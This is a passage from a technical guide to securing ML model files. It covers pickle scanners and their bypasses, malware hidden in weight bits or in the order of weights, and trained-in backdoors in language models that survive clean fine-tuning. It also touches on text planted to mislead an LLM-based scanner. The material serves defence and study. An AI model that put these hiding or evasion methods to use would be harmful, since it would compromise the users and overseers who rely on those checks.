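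The organisation should also keep the original pickle out of its model registry. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers often leave the pickle in the repository after converting a model. A program that downloads the whole repository gets both copies and may load the pickle.

### Weights-only mode

By default, weights-only mode permits little more than a few simple types and the functions that rebuild tensors, according to the comments in Debian's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*. Users can allow additional types and functions.

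Kellas and colleagues recorded the file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained pickle files. This figure is approximate because the researchers identified formats by file extension. Many of the repositories with pickle files also offered safetensors.

They then took the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickles and traced the imports in each file without running it. They could examine 1,426 of them. In 219, or 15.4%, at least one file needed an import that weights-only mode would refuse. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Only 36 imports caused all the refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and transformers.

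An organisation could therefore require weights-only mode for downloaded models and expect most of them to load. Training checkpoints will probably fail to load more often, because they tend to hold more leftover objects than the published models in the study.

When a file fails to load, PyTorch's error message suggests either turning the protection off, which a hurried engineer may well do, or adding the blocked import to the allowlist. PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` function lists imports outside the current allowlist without loading the file, so staff can review them first. It can miss types that the pickle builds while loading, such as certain NumPy number types. Staff can reasonably allow a specific settings class after reading its code, but allowing a general-purpose function like `getattr` is unsafe because an attacker could use it too.

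Weights-only mode protects only the calls that use it. Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library Flair, turn it off so that their own models will load. The medical-imaging framework MONAI used it in one part of its code but loaded training checkpoints unsafely elsewhere, according to GitHub's *MONAI* (2025). Version 1.5.1 fixed this. Lightning had a similar problem up to version 2.6.0 (Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31221*). Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58659* describes a subtler flaw in versions up to 2.6.5. Lightning could import a module named in a checkpoint's settings even when weights-only mode was on, because it treated the data that PyTorch's loader returned as safe.

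Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 makes every call to `torch.load` use weights-only mode, including calls inside other people's libraries. This is a good default for training machines. It has no effect on code that calls Python's pickle module directly, so `.metadata` and `.joblib` files need their own checks. Bandit, an open-source tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, has a rule, *B614*, that can find unsafe uses of `torch.load` in a team's own programs.

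The restricted loader has also had serious flaws. In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed that a malicious checkpoint could run code even in weights-only mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), and upgrading to 2.6.0 fixed it. PyTorch's security page had previously described the mode as safe, so teams that followed its advice were also exposed.

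Upgrading to 2.6.0 is no longer enough. In January 2026 PyTorch disclosed CVE-2026-24747, another flaw that Zhou had found, which is fixed in version 2.10.0. The restricted loader did not properly check some instructions, or whether a tensor's stated size matched the data in the file, so a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and perhaps run code (OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026)). Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in the trixie release as vulnerable, so a team that gets PyTorch from its operating system should check the version.

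PyTorch's documentation now warns that the mode does not prevent a file from exhausting a machine's resources, and that memory corruption may still be possible. Even so, the mode removes the easiest attack, and an organisation should use it on files that have already passed a scan.

### A separate allowlist for each library

One fixed list will always be too short for some libraries. PickleBall, a system by Kellas and colleagues, generates a list for each library from its source code. It starts with the model class the user expects to load and keeps a queue of classes to examine.

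For each class, PickleBall checks whether the library defines a `__reduce__` method, which specifies the function pickle calls to rebuild the object. If so, PickleBall permits that function and adds the types of its arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes. The analysis ends when the queue is empty.

In the paper's example, a class called `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall permits the class and moves on to `Tensor`. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method that names a function called `read_weights_to_tensor`, so PickleBall permits that function as well. The function's only argument is a string, which needs no import, so the analysis ends there. PickleBall would not permit a pickle to import `os.system`, because a real `Model` never needs it.

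PickleBall keeps one list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For the speech library huggingsound, the models used three imports, while PickleBall's analysis permitted 767. It permitted calls to only 61 of those, which gives an attacker far fewer calls to exploit.

A modified unpickler then enforces the lists. If a file contains an import that is not permitted, the loader replaces it with a dummy object and continues, so a model can still load when the missing item is a leftover record that nobody needs. The dummy raises a security error if anything tries to use it.

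In tests on 16 libraries, PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files. It correctly loaded 201 of 252 harmless models (79.8%), compared with 62.3% for weights-only mode. It took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and usually slowed loading by less than 2%.

PickleBall is complicated to set up, as Ohayon and colleagues object. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the libraries by hand before the analysis would work, and each library update requires a new analysis. PickleBall builds its lists from source code, and Kellas and colleagues used harmless models only for testing, so Ohayon and colleagues seem mistaken in objecting that it depends on models already known to be harmless. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that combines permitted functions to cause harm, but they don't rule one out.

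A bigger drawback for organisations that train models is that PickleBall often misses objects that a program attaches to a model after creating it. The paper's examples include optimiser data. The researchers counted a load as successful if the model gave its usual answers, and did not test whether training could resume. Replacing an optimiser object with a dummy does no harm when the model is only answering questions, but it would stop training from resuming. PickleBall therefore suits downloaded models from libraries such as Flair better than a team's own training checkpoints. The team controls the code that saves its own checkpoints, so it can save plainer data instead.

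### An inventory for one team

Suppose a team downloads one base model with seven billion weights and trains it for ten days on eight machines, each with eight processors. The team uses transformers and saves a distributed checkpoint every hour. With 16-bit weights and two 32-bit averages per weight, each checkpoint takes up about 70 gigabytes. The run produces 240 checkpoints, which contain at least 15,600 files and total nearly 17 terabytes.

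The team could write its inventory like this:

| Item | Permitted format | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | Safetensors, from one fixed version of the repository | Scan the whole folder on arrival; load only the scanned copy |
| Base model settings, tokenizer and chat template | JSON or plain text; no Python files without a review | Read the template and look for custom code in the settings |
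| Hourly checkpoints, main files | PyTorch's distributed format | Scan just before loading; force weights-only mode with PyTorch 2.10.0 or later |
| Hourly checkpoints, `.metadata` | Pickle | Compare its imports with a short list of PyTorch's metadata classes before every load |
| `training_args.bin` | None | Save the settings as JSON and delete the file |
| Final release | Safetensors, JSON and plain text | Convert on an isolated machine; reject the folder if it contains a pickle or unexpected code; scan it again |

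The hourly checkpoints make up almost all of the data, but most will never be loaded again. If the run crashes six times, the team has to check one checkpoint before each restart, six in all, plus any it wants to evaluate. Scanning all 240 as they are saved might reveal a compromised machine sooner, but it would not catch a file that somebody altered afterwards. Only the training job should be able to write to the checkpoint folder, and nobody should copy a raw checkpoint to a laptop.

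If the base model were available only as a pickle, the team would list its imports, try loading it in weights-only mode on the isolated machine, and convert it. They would do the same with a checkpoint from a partner. If that checkpoint needed an unfamiliar class, the team could ask the partner to save the weights again as safetensors, which is usually quicker than reviewing the partner's training code.

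## How scanners look for code and hidden files

The meaning of a "no issues found" result depends on how the scanner examined the file. Most products combine several of the six methods described here. Import checking is the most common, and it produces most of the pickle warnings on Hugging Face.

### Import checking

An import checker lists the functions and classes that a pickle asks for, without running the pickle. It has to find the pickle first, and file names are a poor guide, because an ending like `.bin` can mean several formats. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, identified formats by the first bytes of each file. They tried these patterns in order:

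| Start of the file | Format |
|---|---|
| `\x93NUMPY` | NumPy array |
| `\x89HDF` | HDF5 |
| An eight-byte number N, then N bytes of valid JSON | Safetensors |
| `PK\x03\x04` | ZIP archive, whose entries need the same check |
| `\x80` | Pickle |

The oldest pickle versions do not start with that last byte, so a scanner should also try to read unrecognised files as pickles. It should continue past the first STOP opcode too, because PyTorch's older layout puts several pickles one after another in a single file.

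The rest of the procedure looks roughly like this:

```
scan(data, depth):
    if depth or unpacked size is over the limit:
        return INCOMPLETE
    if data is an archive or a compressed file:
        return the worst result of scan(entry, depth + 1) over all entries
    for each pickle in data:
        for each opcode, in order:
            update a copy of the stack and memo
            if the opcode imports something:
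                add its module and name to the list of imports
        if any opcode or imported name is unreadable:
            add the finding INCOMPLETE
    for each import:
        on the denylist   -> add the finding DANGEROUS
        on the allowlist  -> add nothing
        on neither list   -> add the finding UNKNOWN
    return the worst finding, or PASS if there are none
```

DANGEROUS should outrank INCOMPLETE, and INCOMPLETE should outrank UNKNOWN. The scanner will then report a dangerous import even if the rest of the pickle is broken, which Picklescan failed to do in the ReversingLabs case. The limit at the start protects the scanner from archives that expand to an enormous size. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, which documents a scanner for many model formats, gives a warning threshold of 100 times the compressed size.

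Scanners that rely on a denylist let unknown imports pass, while those that rely on an allowlist flag them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three open-source scanners that differ in this way. ModelScan, from Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist, and Picklescan uses both.

A complete denylist would have to name every dangerous function in practically every Python library, which Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes as impossible in practice. For its own allowlist, the company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most of them used the same few imports. It considers an import safe only if it meets four conditions:

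- It cannot run code or cause code to run, whether the code is Python, a shell command or something else.
- It cannot read or change an object's attributes or items.
- It cannot import or fetch other Python objects.
- It cannot start another round of unpickling, even indirectly.

`getattr` fails the second condition, so a scanner that applies these rules will flag many harmless `training_args.bin` files.

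Import checking is fast. The three scanners averaged between 0.16 and 0.25 seconds per file when Qin and colleagues ran them on a laptop, although some of the files were many gigabytes. However, the method does not show how the pickle uses an import. Picklescan's warning about `getattr`, for example, includes the function's name but not which attribute the pickle looks up or what happens to that attribute afterwards.

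### Decompiling and tracing values

Fickling can supply that information by converting a pickle to ordinary Python. It has its own version of the unpickler, which goes through the opcodes in order. Wherever the real loader would import or call something, Fickling writes down the equivalent line of Python and continues. In Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021), the developers added a harmless call to a pickled list and got this output:

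```
_var0 = eval('print("Hello World!")')
result = [1, '2', {3: 4}]
```

`eval` runs text as Python code, which here would only print a greeting. The second line rebuilds the list without using `_var0`. Fickling reports the unused variable as suspicious because a call that rebuilds part of a model normally returns something the model needs. An unused value is weaker evidence than a dangerous import, according to Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems*, but it helps an analyst understand what the import was for.

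Decompiling is also a good way to settle doubtful cases by hand. Ohayon and colleagues combined Picklescan's code for finding pickles with Fickling's decompiler, and used the resulting Python to label the 727 files in their main dataset without having to load any suspicious ones.

The decompiled program shows only the names of functions and the arguments they receive, so the reader has to know what each function does. The output for a large model can contain thousands of calls that rebuild tensors, and one malicious line among them is easy to overlook.

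DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, shortens the output before anyone reads it. It lets the real framework open the file, for example through `torch.load`, intercepts each pickle just before Python would run it, and works through the opcodes itself. When the pickle imports, calls or changes something that is not on PyTorch's list of safe imports, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack and records which earlier values went into it.

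Once DITTO reaches the end, it starts from each risky operation and follows these records backwards, keeping only the steps that contributed to it. For one malicious model that called `eval`, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two. Across the test set, it removed 86.5% of the steps on average.

A language model reads what remains, classifies the file as probably benign or probably malicious, and gives a reason. This step takes 4.0 of the 4.2 seconds that DITTO needs for an average file. It also makes the result less dependable. In seven of the 20 false alarms the researchers examined, the language model had described harmless behaviour and then returned the verdict "likely malicious".

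An attacker could also put text in the pickle to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried one such message and DITTO still reported the attack, but one test is weak evidence that DITTO resists such messages. DITTO keeps the shortened trace, which doesn't include the language model's assessment, so an analyst can check the verdict against it.

### Dynamic scans

A dynamic scan loads the checkpoint on an isolated machine and records what the loading program does. The most useful things to record are system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. A payload must make some of these requests to send a stolen file to a server, however an attacker disguises it.

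ModelTracer, the tool that Casey and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. Start a Docker container, which separates the test from the rest of the machine.
2. Switch on `sys.settrace`, a Python feature that records function calls, and use the Linux program `strace` to record system calls. Both are necessary, because Python's recorder cannot follow the compiled code inside many libraries.
3. Load the checkpoint and stop recording.
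4. Search the records for `socket` and `connect`, which open network connections, `execve`, which starts a program, and `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions. Search for Python's `exec` and `eval` as well.
5. Have a person examine every match.

The last step is essential because 72 of the 86 files that ModelTracer flagged, out of 12,973, were harmless. Each of the 72 had opened a network socket at the computer's own address and immediately closed it, probably to test whether networking worked. The popular Python library urllib3 runs a similar test whenever a program imports it, so the alarms may have come from a library that the models needed.

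*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool that has a list of what a framework normally does while loading or running a model and reports everything else. To compile the list, the researchers ran 600 harmless models of their own and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They sorted the system calls into actions, such as reading a particular file, and an analyst approved each new action before it was added. The list has only 27 different entries across PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow.

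RE-MOAT imports the necessary libraries before it starts recording, which should prevent most false alarms of the kind that ModelTracer produced. It also works the same way for pickles, Keras files and TensorFlow models, because it examines a file's effects on the computer and ignores how the file stores its code.

On a laptop, RE-MOAT took at most about two seconds to prepare, and tracing added at most about three seconds. Setting up a suitable machine is more work, because it needs enough memory for the checkpoint and the right version of every library. In their largest test, Digregorio and colleagues excluded 10,815 of 88,789 files (about 12%) because required libraries were not installed. A file that fails to load for this reason has not passed the scan, because a payload might come after the point where loading stopped.

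An organisation that trains models will probably have this problem more often than most, because its checkpoints refer to its own classes. It should build the test machine from the same software image as its training machines, but without any keys or data. A disposable virtual machine is safer than a container, because a container shares its host's kernel.

A dynamic scan can detect only what a file does during the test. Digregorio and colleagues excluded three malicious files from one comparison because the payloads needed Windows and the test machine ran Linux. Trail of Bits warned in 2021 that code in a pickle could behave differently depending on the time of day or the computer's name. RE-MOAT has no protection against a payload that checks whether it is being observed, although the researchers knew of no model that did this.

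Some harmful code may not need unusual system calls. A payload that only changed the model's weights in memory would look like normal loading to RE-MOAT. The tool also doesn't cover training, only loading and inference (running a finished model on new inputs), so it could miss code that waits until a training run resumes.

### Learned classifiers

Ohayon and colleagues trained a program to recognise malicious pickles by how often they use each opcode. Their scanner, SafePickle, represents a file as a list of shares, one for each opcode:

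fᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here cᵢ is the number of times opcode i occurs in the file, and n is the number of different opcodes. The shares add up to 1, so files of different lengths can be compared.

Trail of Bits used the list `[1, '2', {3: 4}]` to demonstrate Fickling. Its pickle has 15 opcodes. Adding `Decimal('2.5')`, an exact decimal number, to the end of the list takes four more in a simplified version: `GLOBAL` imports `Decimal`, `SHORT_BINUNICODE` pushes the text '2.5', `TUPLE1` packs it as an argument, and `REDUCE` calls `Decimal`.

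| Opcode | Count before | Share before | Count after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIZE | 3 | 0.200 | 3 | 0.158 |
| BININT1 | 3 | 0.200 | 3 | 0.158 |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | 1 | 0.067 | 2 | 0.105 |
| GLOBAL | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.053 |
| TUPLE1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.053 |
| REDUCE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.053 |
| Eight others, each | 1 | 0.067 | 1 | 0.053 |

SafePickle passes the shares to a classifier. One version is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees to decide whether a file is malicious, and was trained on files that people had already labelled. Ohayon and colleagues also tried methods that train only on harmless files and flag any file that differs too much from them.

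The classifier does not receive the names of the imports, so a pickle that passed a command to `os.system` could have exactly the same shares as the one that creates a decimal number. SafePickle therefore needs no list of dangerous functions and might recognise a new attack by its general shape. But it cannot link an alarm to a particular import, so an analyst would have to decompile the file to find out what was wrong.

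A single call also has less effect in a larger file. Four extra opcodes are 21% of the longer example, but less than 0.1% of a pickle with 5,000 opcodes.

Ohayon and colleagues report average times per file of 0.9 milliseconds for the random forest and 0.016 milliseconds for CatBoost, another classifier, and say these times include reading the opcodes. That is hard to believe, because Python can process perhaps a few dozen opcodes in 0.016 milliseconds. The figures probably cover only the final classification. The method should still be fast, since reading a pickle's opcodes is also the first step of import checking.

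The classifier was trained on public models, so it may treat a team's own checkpoints as unusual. The team could instead compare opcode counts across checkpoints that one script saves during one run. These counts should be almost identical, so even a small change is worth investigating. Comparing the checkpoints' import lists would be even simpler.

### One harmless checkpoint, four methods

Suppose a training script saves a small settings file alongside the weights. The file contains a dictionary with one entry, which tells the program to save checkpoints after a fixed number of steps. The transformers library represents that choice as a named option, `IntervalStrategy.STEPS`. Decompiled, the pickle looks like this:

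```
from transformers.trainer_utils import IntervalStrategy
_var0 = getattr(IntervalStrategy, 'STEPS')
result = {'save_strategy': _var0}
```

The file is invented, but Qin and colleagues found the same lookup in a real model on Hugging Face, `knalin55/CUNI_FT-CROSS-LoRA`. The four methods should treat the invented file as follows:

| Method | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Import check, denylist that includes `getattr` | Dangerous | The name matches, whatever the arguments |
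| Import check, short allowlist | Rejected | Neither `getattr` nor `IntervalStrategy` is on the list |
| Decompiling, with a person reading the result | Harmless | The call looks up a fixed option, and the dictionary uses the value |
| Dynamic scan for suspicious calls | Possibly flagged | Importing transformers may load a library that opens a socket |
| Dynamic scan against expected actions | Harmless | The library is already loaded, and the lookup makes no system call |
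| Opcode classifier | Hard to predict | GLOBAL makes up two of only ten opcodes, an unusually high share |

On the real model, ModelScan, Picklescan and Fickling all raised an alarm, while DITTO recognised the lookup as harmless.

Alarms from two different methods do not prove that a file is malicious either. Digregorio and colleagues describe `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment.bin`, which Kellas and colleagues had included among their malicious examples. Fickling flagged it for importing transformers, and ModelTracer flagged it because a library the model depended on opened a socket. Hugging Face's scanners let it pass. Digregorio and colleagues inspected the file and found no payload, as did Qin and colleagues. Both alarms came from ordinary software that the model needed. Reading the decompiled lines around the import would have been the quickest way to discover this.

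### Signatures, hashes and reputation databases

Antivirus programs compare files with signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. ClamAV, a free antivirus program that Hugging Face runs on uploads, works mainly this way. Security researchers often share signatures as rules in a language called YARA, and Düzgün published a set of these rules for the GGUF trojans with the findings.

A hash lookup requires even less analysis. The scanner calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, and looks it up in a database of previously examined files. VirusTotal, the best-known such database, holds results from dozens of antivirus engines. Ohayon and colleagues sent it only the hashes of their files and counted a file as malicious if at least one engine had flagged it. Sending only hashes also lets an organisation check confidential models without uploading their weights. It should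 use SHA-256 hashes instead of the older MD5, because attackers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash.

A hash lookup recognises only exact copies of known files, because changing one byte produces a completely different hash. It will find no match for a checkpoint that a training job saved an hour ago, whether or not the file is safe. Signatures can recognise modified copies, but only if the pattern survives. Compression removes it, as happened with one of the GGUF trojans.

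These methods were also slow in tests by Ohayon and colleagues, where ClamAV took an average of 11.9 seconds per file and a VirusTotal lookup took 3.1 seconds. The methods are most useful for checking the ordinary software that comes with a model, such as compiled libraries and Windows scripts, which antivirus companies know much better than pickles.

Reputation databases also rate web addresses, so a scanner can look up any address it finds in a pickle or script. But a good rating is weak evidence that the file is harmless. The fake Llama model that JFrog discovered sent stolen data to Hugging Face, which almost any database would rate as safe.

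An organisation can also use hashes to detect changes to its own checkpoints. A team records a checkpoint's hash when it approves the file, then calculates the hash again later and compares the two. The team must keep the recorded hash where an attacker cannot edit it. In 2021 Trail of Bits criticised a download check in TensorFlow because it took the expected hash from the file's own name, which anyone could change.

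### Structural checks

A structural check compares a file with the rules of its format. The simplest one calculates where the file should end. In a GGUF file, that is the end of the last tensor, whose position is measured from the start of the data section. If the data section starts at byte 4,096 and the last tensor ends 10,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 10,004,096 bytes long, apart from a little padding. If it is 12,504,096 bytes long, the extra 2.5 million bytes don't belong to any tensor listed in the header.

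The scanner needs only the header and the file's length to find extra data, so the check is as quick for a huge model as for a tiny one. It cannot identify the extra bytes, but there is rarely a good reason to keep them. Düzgün's gguf-radar can also rebuild a GGUF file without them, leaving the weights unchanged. Düzgün counts four places in a GGUF file where data can hide, and known malware has used two of them, the chat template and the space after the last tensor.

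Other structural checks list the parts of a model that can do more than arithmetic. Promptfoo gives checks for about thirty file types, including these:

| Format | What the scanner looks for |
|---|---|
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Operations that read or write files, or call Python functions |
| TensorFlow Lite, for phones and small devices | Custom operations, and a feature that makes the full set of TensorFlow operations available |
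| Keras | Lambda layers and other custom code |
| ONNX | Custom operators, and data files outside the model's own folder |
| TensorRT, for NVIDIA chips | References to compiled libraries |
| NumPy | Arrays of Python objects, which need pickle |
| ZIP and TAR | Entries that would unpack outside the chosen folder |

These checks find features that an attacker could use, but many harmless models also contain them. Coverage also differs between products. Promptfoo's description of its HDF5 check does not mention references to other local files, which the AI agent used against Hugging Face. A team that accepts `.h5` files should ask its supplier whether the scanner detects these references.

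ModelAudit searches chat templates for expressions designed to escape the template engine and run Python, as in the llama-cpp-python flaw. This search could miss the malicious GGUF templates that Düzgün found, because they contain no such expressions, so chat templates also need a second, different check.

A more useful check for those attacks would list every condition that depends on the user's words and every long piece of fixed text that the template can add. Some legitimate templates contain both. For example, some models let users switch long reasoning on or off with a keyword, and many templates include a default system prompt. The check would therefore produce a short list for a person to read, ideally next to the original publisher's template.

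### Why scanners miss payloads

Scanners miss malicious code either because their lists are incomplete or because they read a file differently from the program that later loads it.

A denylist lets through any harmful function it omits. Trail of Bits demonstrated this by uploading a malicious test file that Hugging Face's scanners did not detect. Its own tool, Fickling, later turned out to have the same weakness. Before version 0.1.7, Fickling's safety check did not flag several Python modules that can run code, according to Mondoo's *CVE 2026 22609*.

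An incomplete allowlist causes false alarms, and it lets a payload through only if someone has allowed an import that is more powerful than it looks. Dynamic scans also rely on lists, in their case of suspicious behaviours. ModelTracer looks for network activity, new programs and changed permissions, so it could overlook a payload that did something else.

Lists of known attacks also take time to update. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let `.keras` files run code despite Keras's safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face soon added detection rules from Protect AI, but that other scanners on the site still missed such files weeks later. An organisation should therefore update its scanner regularly and rescan stored checkpoints afterwards, because the new version may detect attacks that the old one missed.

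Most scanners use their own code to open archives and interpret opcodes. If that code does not match the framework's, the scanner may miss a pickle that the framework will run. Scanners missed the 7z and TAR files on Hugging Face for this reason. The name "PyTorch file" covers at least eight formats, according to Trail of Bits, and `torch.load` can read four of them. Some files are valid in two formats at once, and can be harmless when read as one but malicious when read as the other.

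A scanner can also find the right pickle and misinterpret it. The EXT opcodes use numbers in place of names, and the name a number refers to can change while the pickle runs. Qin and colleagues made two test files that relied on this. ModelScan read both without an error and reported nothing.

DITTO avoids many of these differences by letting the framework open the file. It still has to choose the right loading function, which it does by file extension unless the user specifies the function. It also exposes the framework's code to an untrusted file. The PyTorch flaws of 2025 and 2026 show that this code can contain serious mistakes, so DITTO too should run on an isolated machine.

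With any scanner, a team can limit the damage by accepting only formats that both the scanner and its own loading code support.

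## Check the weights for hidden data and trained-in backdoors

Converting a checkpoint to safetensors removes any code that would run on loading, but it copies the weights, including any data an attacker has hidden in them, such as a program, and any backdoor trained into the model. Hidden data does nothing until other software extracts it, whereas a backdoor can work as soon as somebody uses the model.

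### Data in the last bits of the weights

A 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its approximate size and 23 for its exact value. Changing the last of those 23 bits alters the weight by at most one part in about eight million, which has no noticeable effect on the model. An attacker can therefore hide a file in the model by replacing the last bit of each weight with one bit of the file. A model with seven billion weights has room for seven billion bits, or 875 megabytes.

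Most language models use 16-bit weights, which leave less room for hidden data. The common bfloat16 format has only seven bits for precision, so changing the last one can alter a weight by almost 1%. But few attackers need to hide 875 megabytes. A one-megabyte program would use one bit in about one of every 900 weights.

The StegoNet method used low-order bits in this way in 2020. Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, went further and filled three of a weight's four bytes with malware. They overwrote the remaining byte, which holds the sign and most of the size, with one of two fixed values that kept the new weight small. They put 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte image-recognition model, which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy after they retrained the rest of it. None of 58 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the infected models they uploaded. *Energy Considerations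 for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites similar work on ten kinds of model, in which researchers could overwrite 19 to 27 bits of each 32-bit weight.

The loader treats the altered bits as ordinary numbers, so a separate program has to collect them in order, rebuild the hidden file and run it. *Do You Trust Your Model?* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that extracted and ran its own malware, but it relied on code that runs when a library loads the model file using its default method. With safetensors, the extraction code would have to come from elsewhere, such as custom model code or a Python package.

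A file scanner may find that code, but the code can look innocent. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, point out that it can consist mostly of ordinary tensor operations. The step that runs the extracted program is probably harder to disguise, so an analyst should look for that first.

Organisations that train models should also consider whether their weights could leak data. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack that hides the victim's training recipe in the model's weights. If the victim later published the model, the attacker could download it and read the recipe, without the training server ever making a suspicious network connection.

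### Detecting hidden data

The lowest bits of ordinary weights look almost random, as do the bits of a compressed or encrypted file, so such a file can be hard to detect when it is hidden there. *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2023) reports almost perfect detection when the data reached the higher low-order bits, but poor detection when it was only in the lowest ones.

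Gilkarov and Dubin (2024), in *Model X-Ray*, improved on this by turning weights into pictures. They converted each of a weight's four bytes into a grey pixel and trained an image classifier to separate clean models from altered ones. It needed only six models for training. These are the results on other small image-recognition models, where guessing would score 50%:

| Bits replaced in every 32-bit weight | Accuracy |
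|---|---|
| 2 | About 55–65% |
| 3 | About 60% |
| 4 | About 70% |
| 5 | About 80% |
| 6 or more | Up to 100% |

On larger image models, accuracy was at least 70% at six or more bits and reached 100% at 16 bits. The results may not carry over to language models, which usually have 16-bit weights. The researchers also hid data in every weight, whereas an attacker hiding a small program in a large model could leave almost all the weights unchanged.

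MaleficNet 2.0, Hitaj and colleagues' method, is harder to detect. It adds each bit of the payload as a weak signal across many weights and includes error correction, so the payload can survive some damage. They hid 12 malware samples, one at a time, in a 16-bit version of Llama 2, and its average score on a standard knowledge test never fell by more than about one percentage point. Comparing the weight distribution with a clean model's did not reveal the payload, because two clean training runs also produce different distributions.

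Gilkarov and Dubin report that their best classifier reached 80% accuracy on models infected with the original MaleficNet. This is weak evidence because the test set contained 13 infected models and three clean ones, so a scanner that labelled every model infected would have scored 81%.

### Data in the order of the weights

Wood and Stringer found a way to store data without changing the value of any weight. The units inside a layer can be in any order, provided that the weights on both sides of them use the same order. A simple pair of layers computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If P puts the units in a new order and Pᵀ reverses the change, then:

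W₂Pᵀ · ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the model's answers, so an attacker can hide a message in their order. Three units have six possible orders, enough to encode two bits. In general, n units can encode log₂(n!) bits, rounded down. Mistral 7B has 14,336 units in each of its 32 layers, which gives 177,267 bits per layer. The embeddings add a little more, for a total of about 714 kilobytes.

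The researchers filled that space with an animated picture and recovered it perfectly from a safetensors file. The altered model had the same most likely next token as the original 98.7% of the time, and the differences came from rounding during the calculation.

An attacker can use a secret key to choose the starting order, so that nobody without the key can distinguish the message from a random order by examining the weights. But anyone with the original model can see the change immediately, so a team should compare the hash of a downloaded copy with that of the publisher's release.

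### Destroying hidden data

Because detection is unreliable, Wood and Stringer recommend reordering the weights of untrusted models whether or not they contain anything. Rounding and further training can also destroy hidden data, depending on the method:

| Where the data is | Rounding or quantising (storing weights with fewer bits) | Further training | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Destroys anything in the discarded bits | Usually destroys data in weights that change | Destroyed it in every test |
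| Weak signal across many weights | Works in 16-bit models; harsher rounding may destroy it | Survived up to three rounds in image models | Destroyed it in every test |
| Order of the weights | Quantising destroys it | Probably destroys it | Destroyed it in the one full test |

Converting 32-bit weights to bfloat16 discards the last 16 bits of each weight, along with any data hidden there. Further training removes hidden data less reliably because it often leaves some weights unchanged. Training a LoRA adapter keeps the base model's weights frozen, so any data hidden in them stays intact.

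Reordering has to cover the whole model. An earlier tool, NeuPerm, never removed data from the embeddings of TinyLlama, a small language model, and removed MaleficNet data from an attention layer in only 77% of trials. It sometimes left enough weights in their original positions for an extractor to recover the payload. Wood and Stringer's version moves every row or column it reorders, and succeeded in every trial. It changed Mistral's answers about as much as mild 8-bit quantisation does.

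The tool needs details of the model's architecture, and a reordered model will not work with existing LoRA adapters. If the checkpoint includes optimiser state, the team has to reorder that in the same way. It makes sense to reorder untrusted base models before training starts, after any comparison with the publisher's weights.

### Why file checks miss trained-in backdoors

A backdoored checkpoint has the same tensor names, shapes and data types as a clean one. Its weights differ from the clean version's, but any further training also changes a model's weights. The harm depends on how millions or billions of weights act together on a particular input, which a file scanner never calculates.

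Ordinary file scanners cannot detect trained-in backdoors, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers from small models by analysing their weights without running the suspect model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* is therefore slightly too strong in describing such backdoors as undetectable by static inspection.

Khilar also reviews proofs that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights. The proofs cover certain kinds of network and assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites another argument that a backdoor learned from poisoned examples may be easier to recover. Tests of practical detectors for language models have mostly used these learned backdoors.

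An organisation cannot rely on its own training to remove a backdoor. In Khilar's tests, a further round of training on clean data left the attack working 99% of the time. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can even strengthen the planted behaviour. This can happen when the trigger is a phrase that often appears in the later training data. A team should therefore test a model again after training it, even if the base model passed.

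### Reconstructing the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to find the trigger without knowing anything about the backdoor. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. Prompt the model with special markers from its chat template, which can make it repeat training examples.
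2. Find phrases that stand out in the output.
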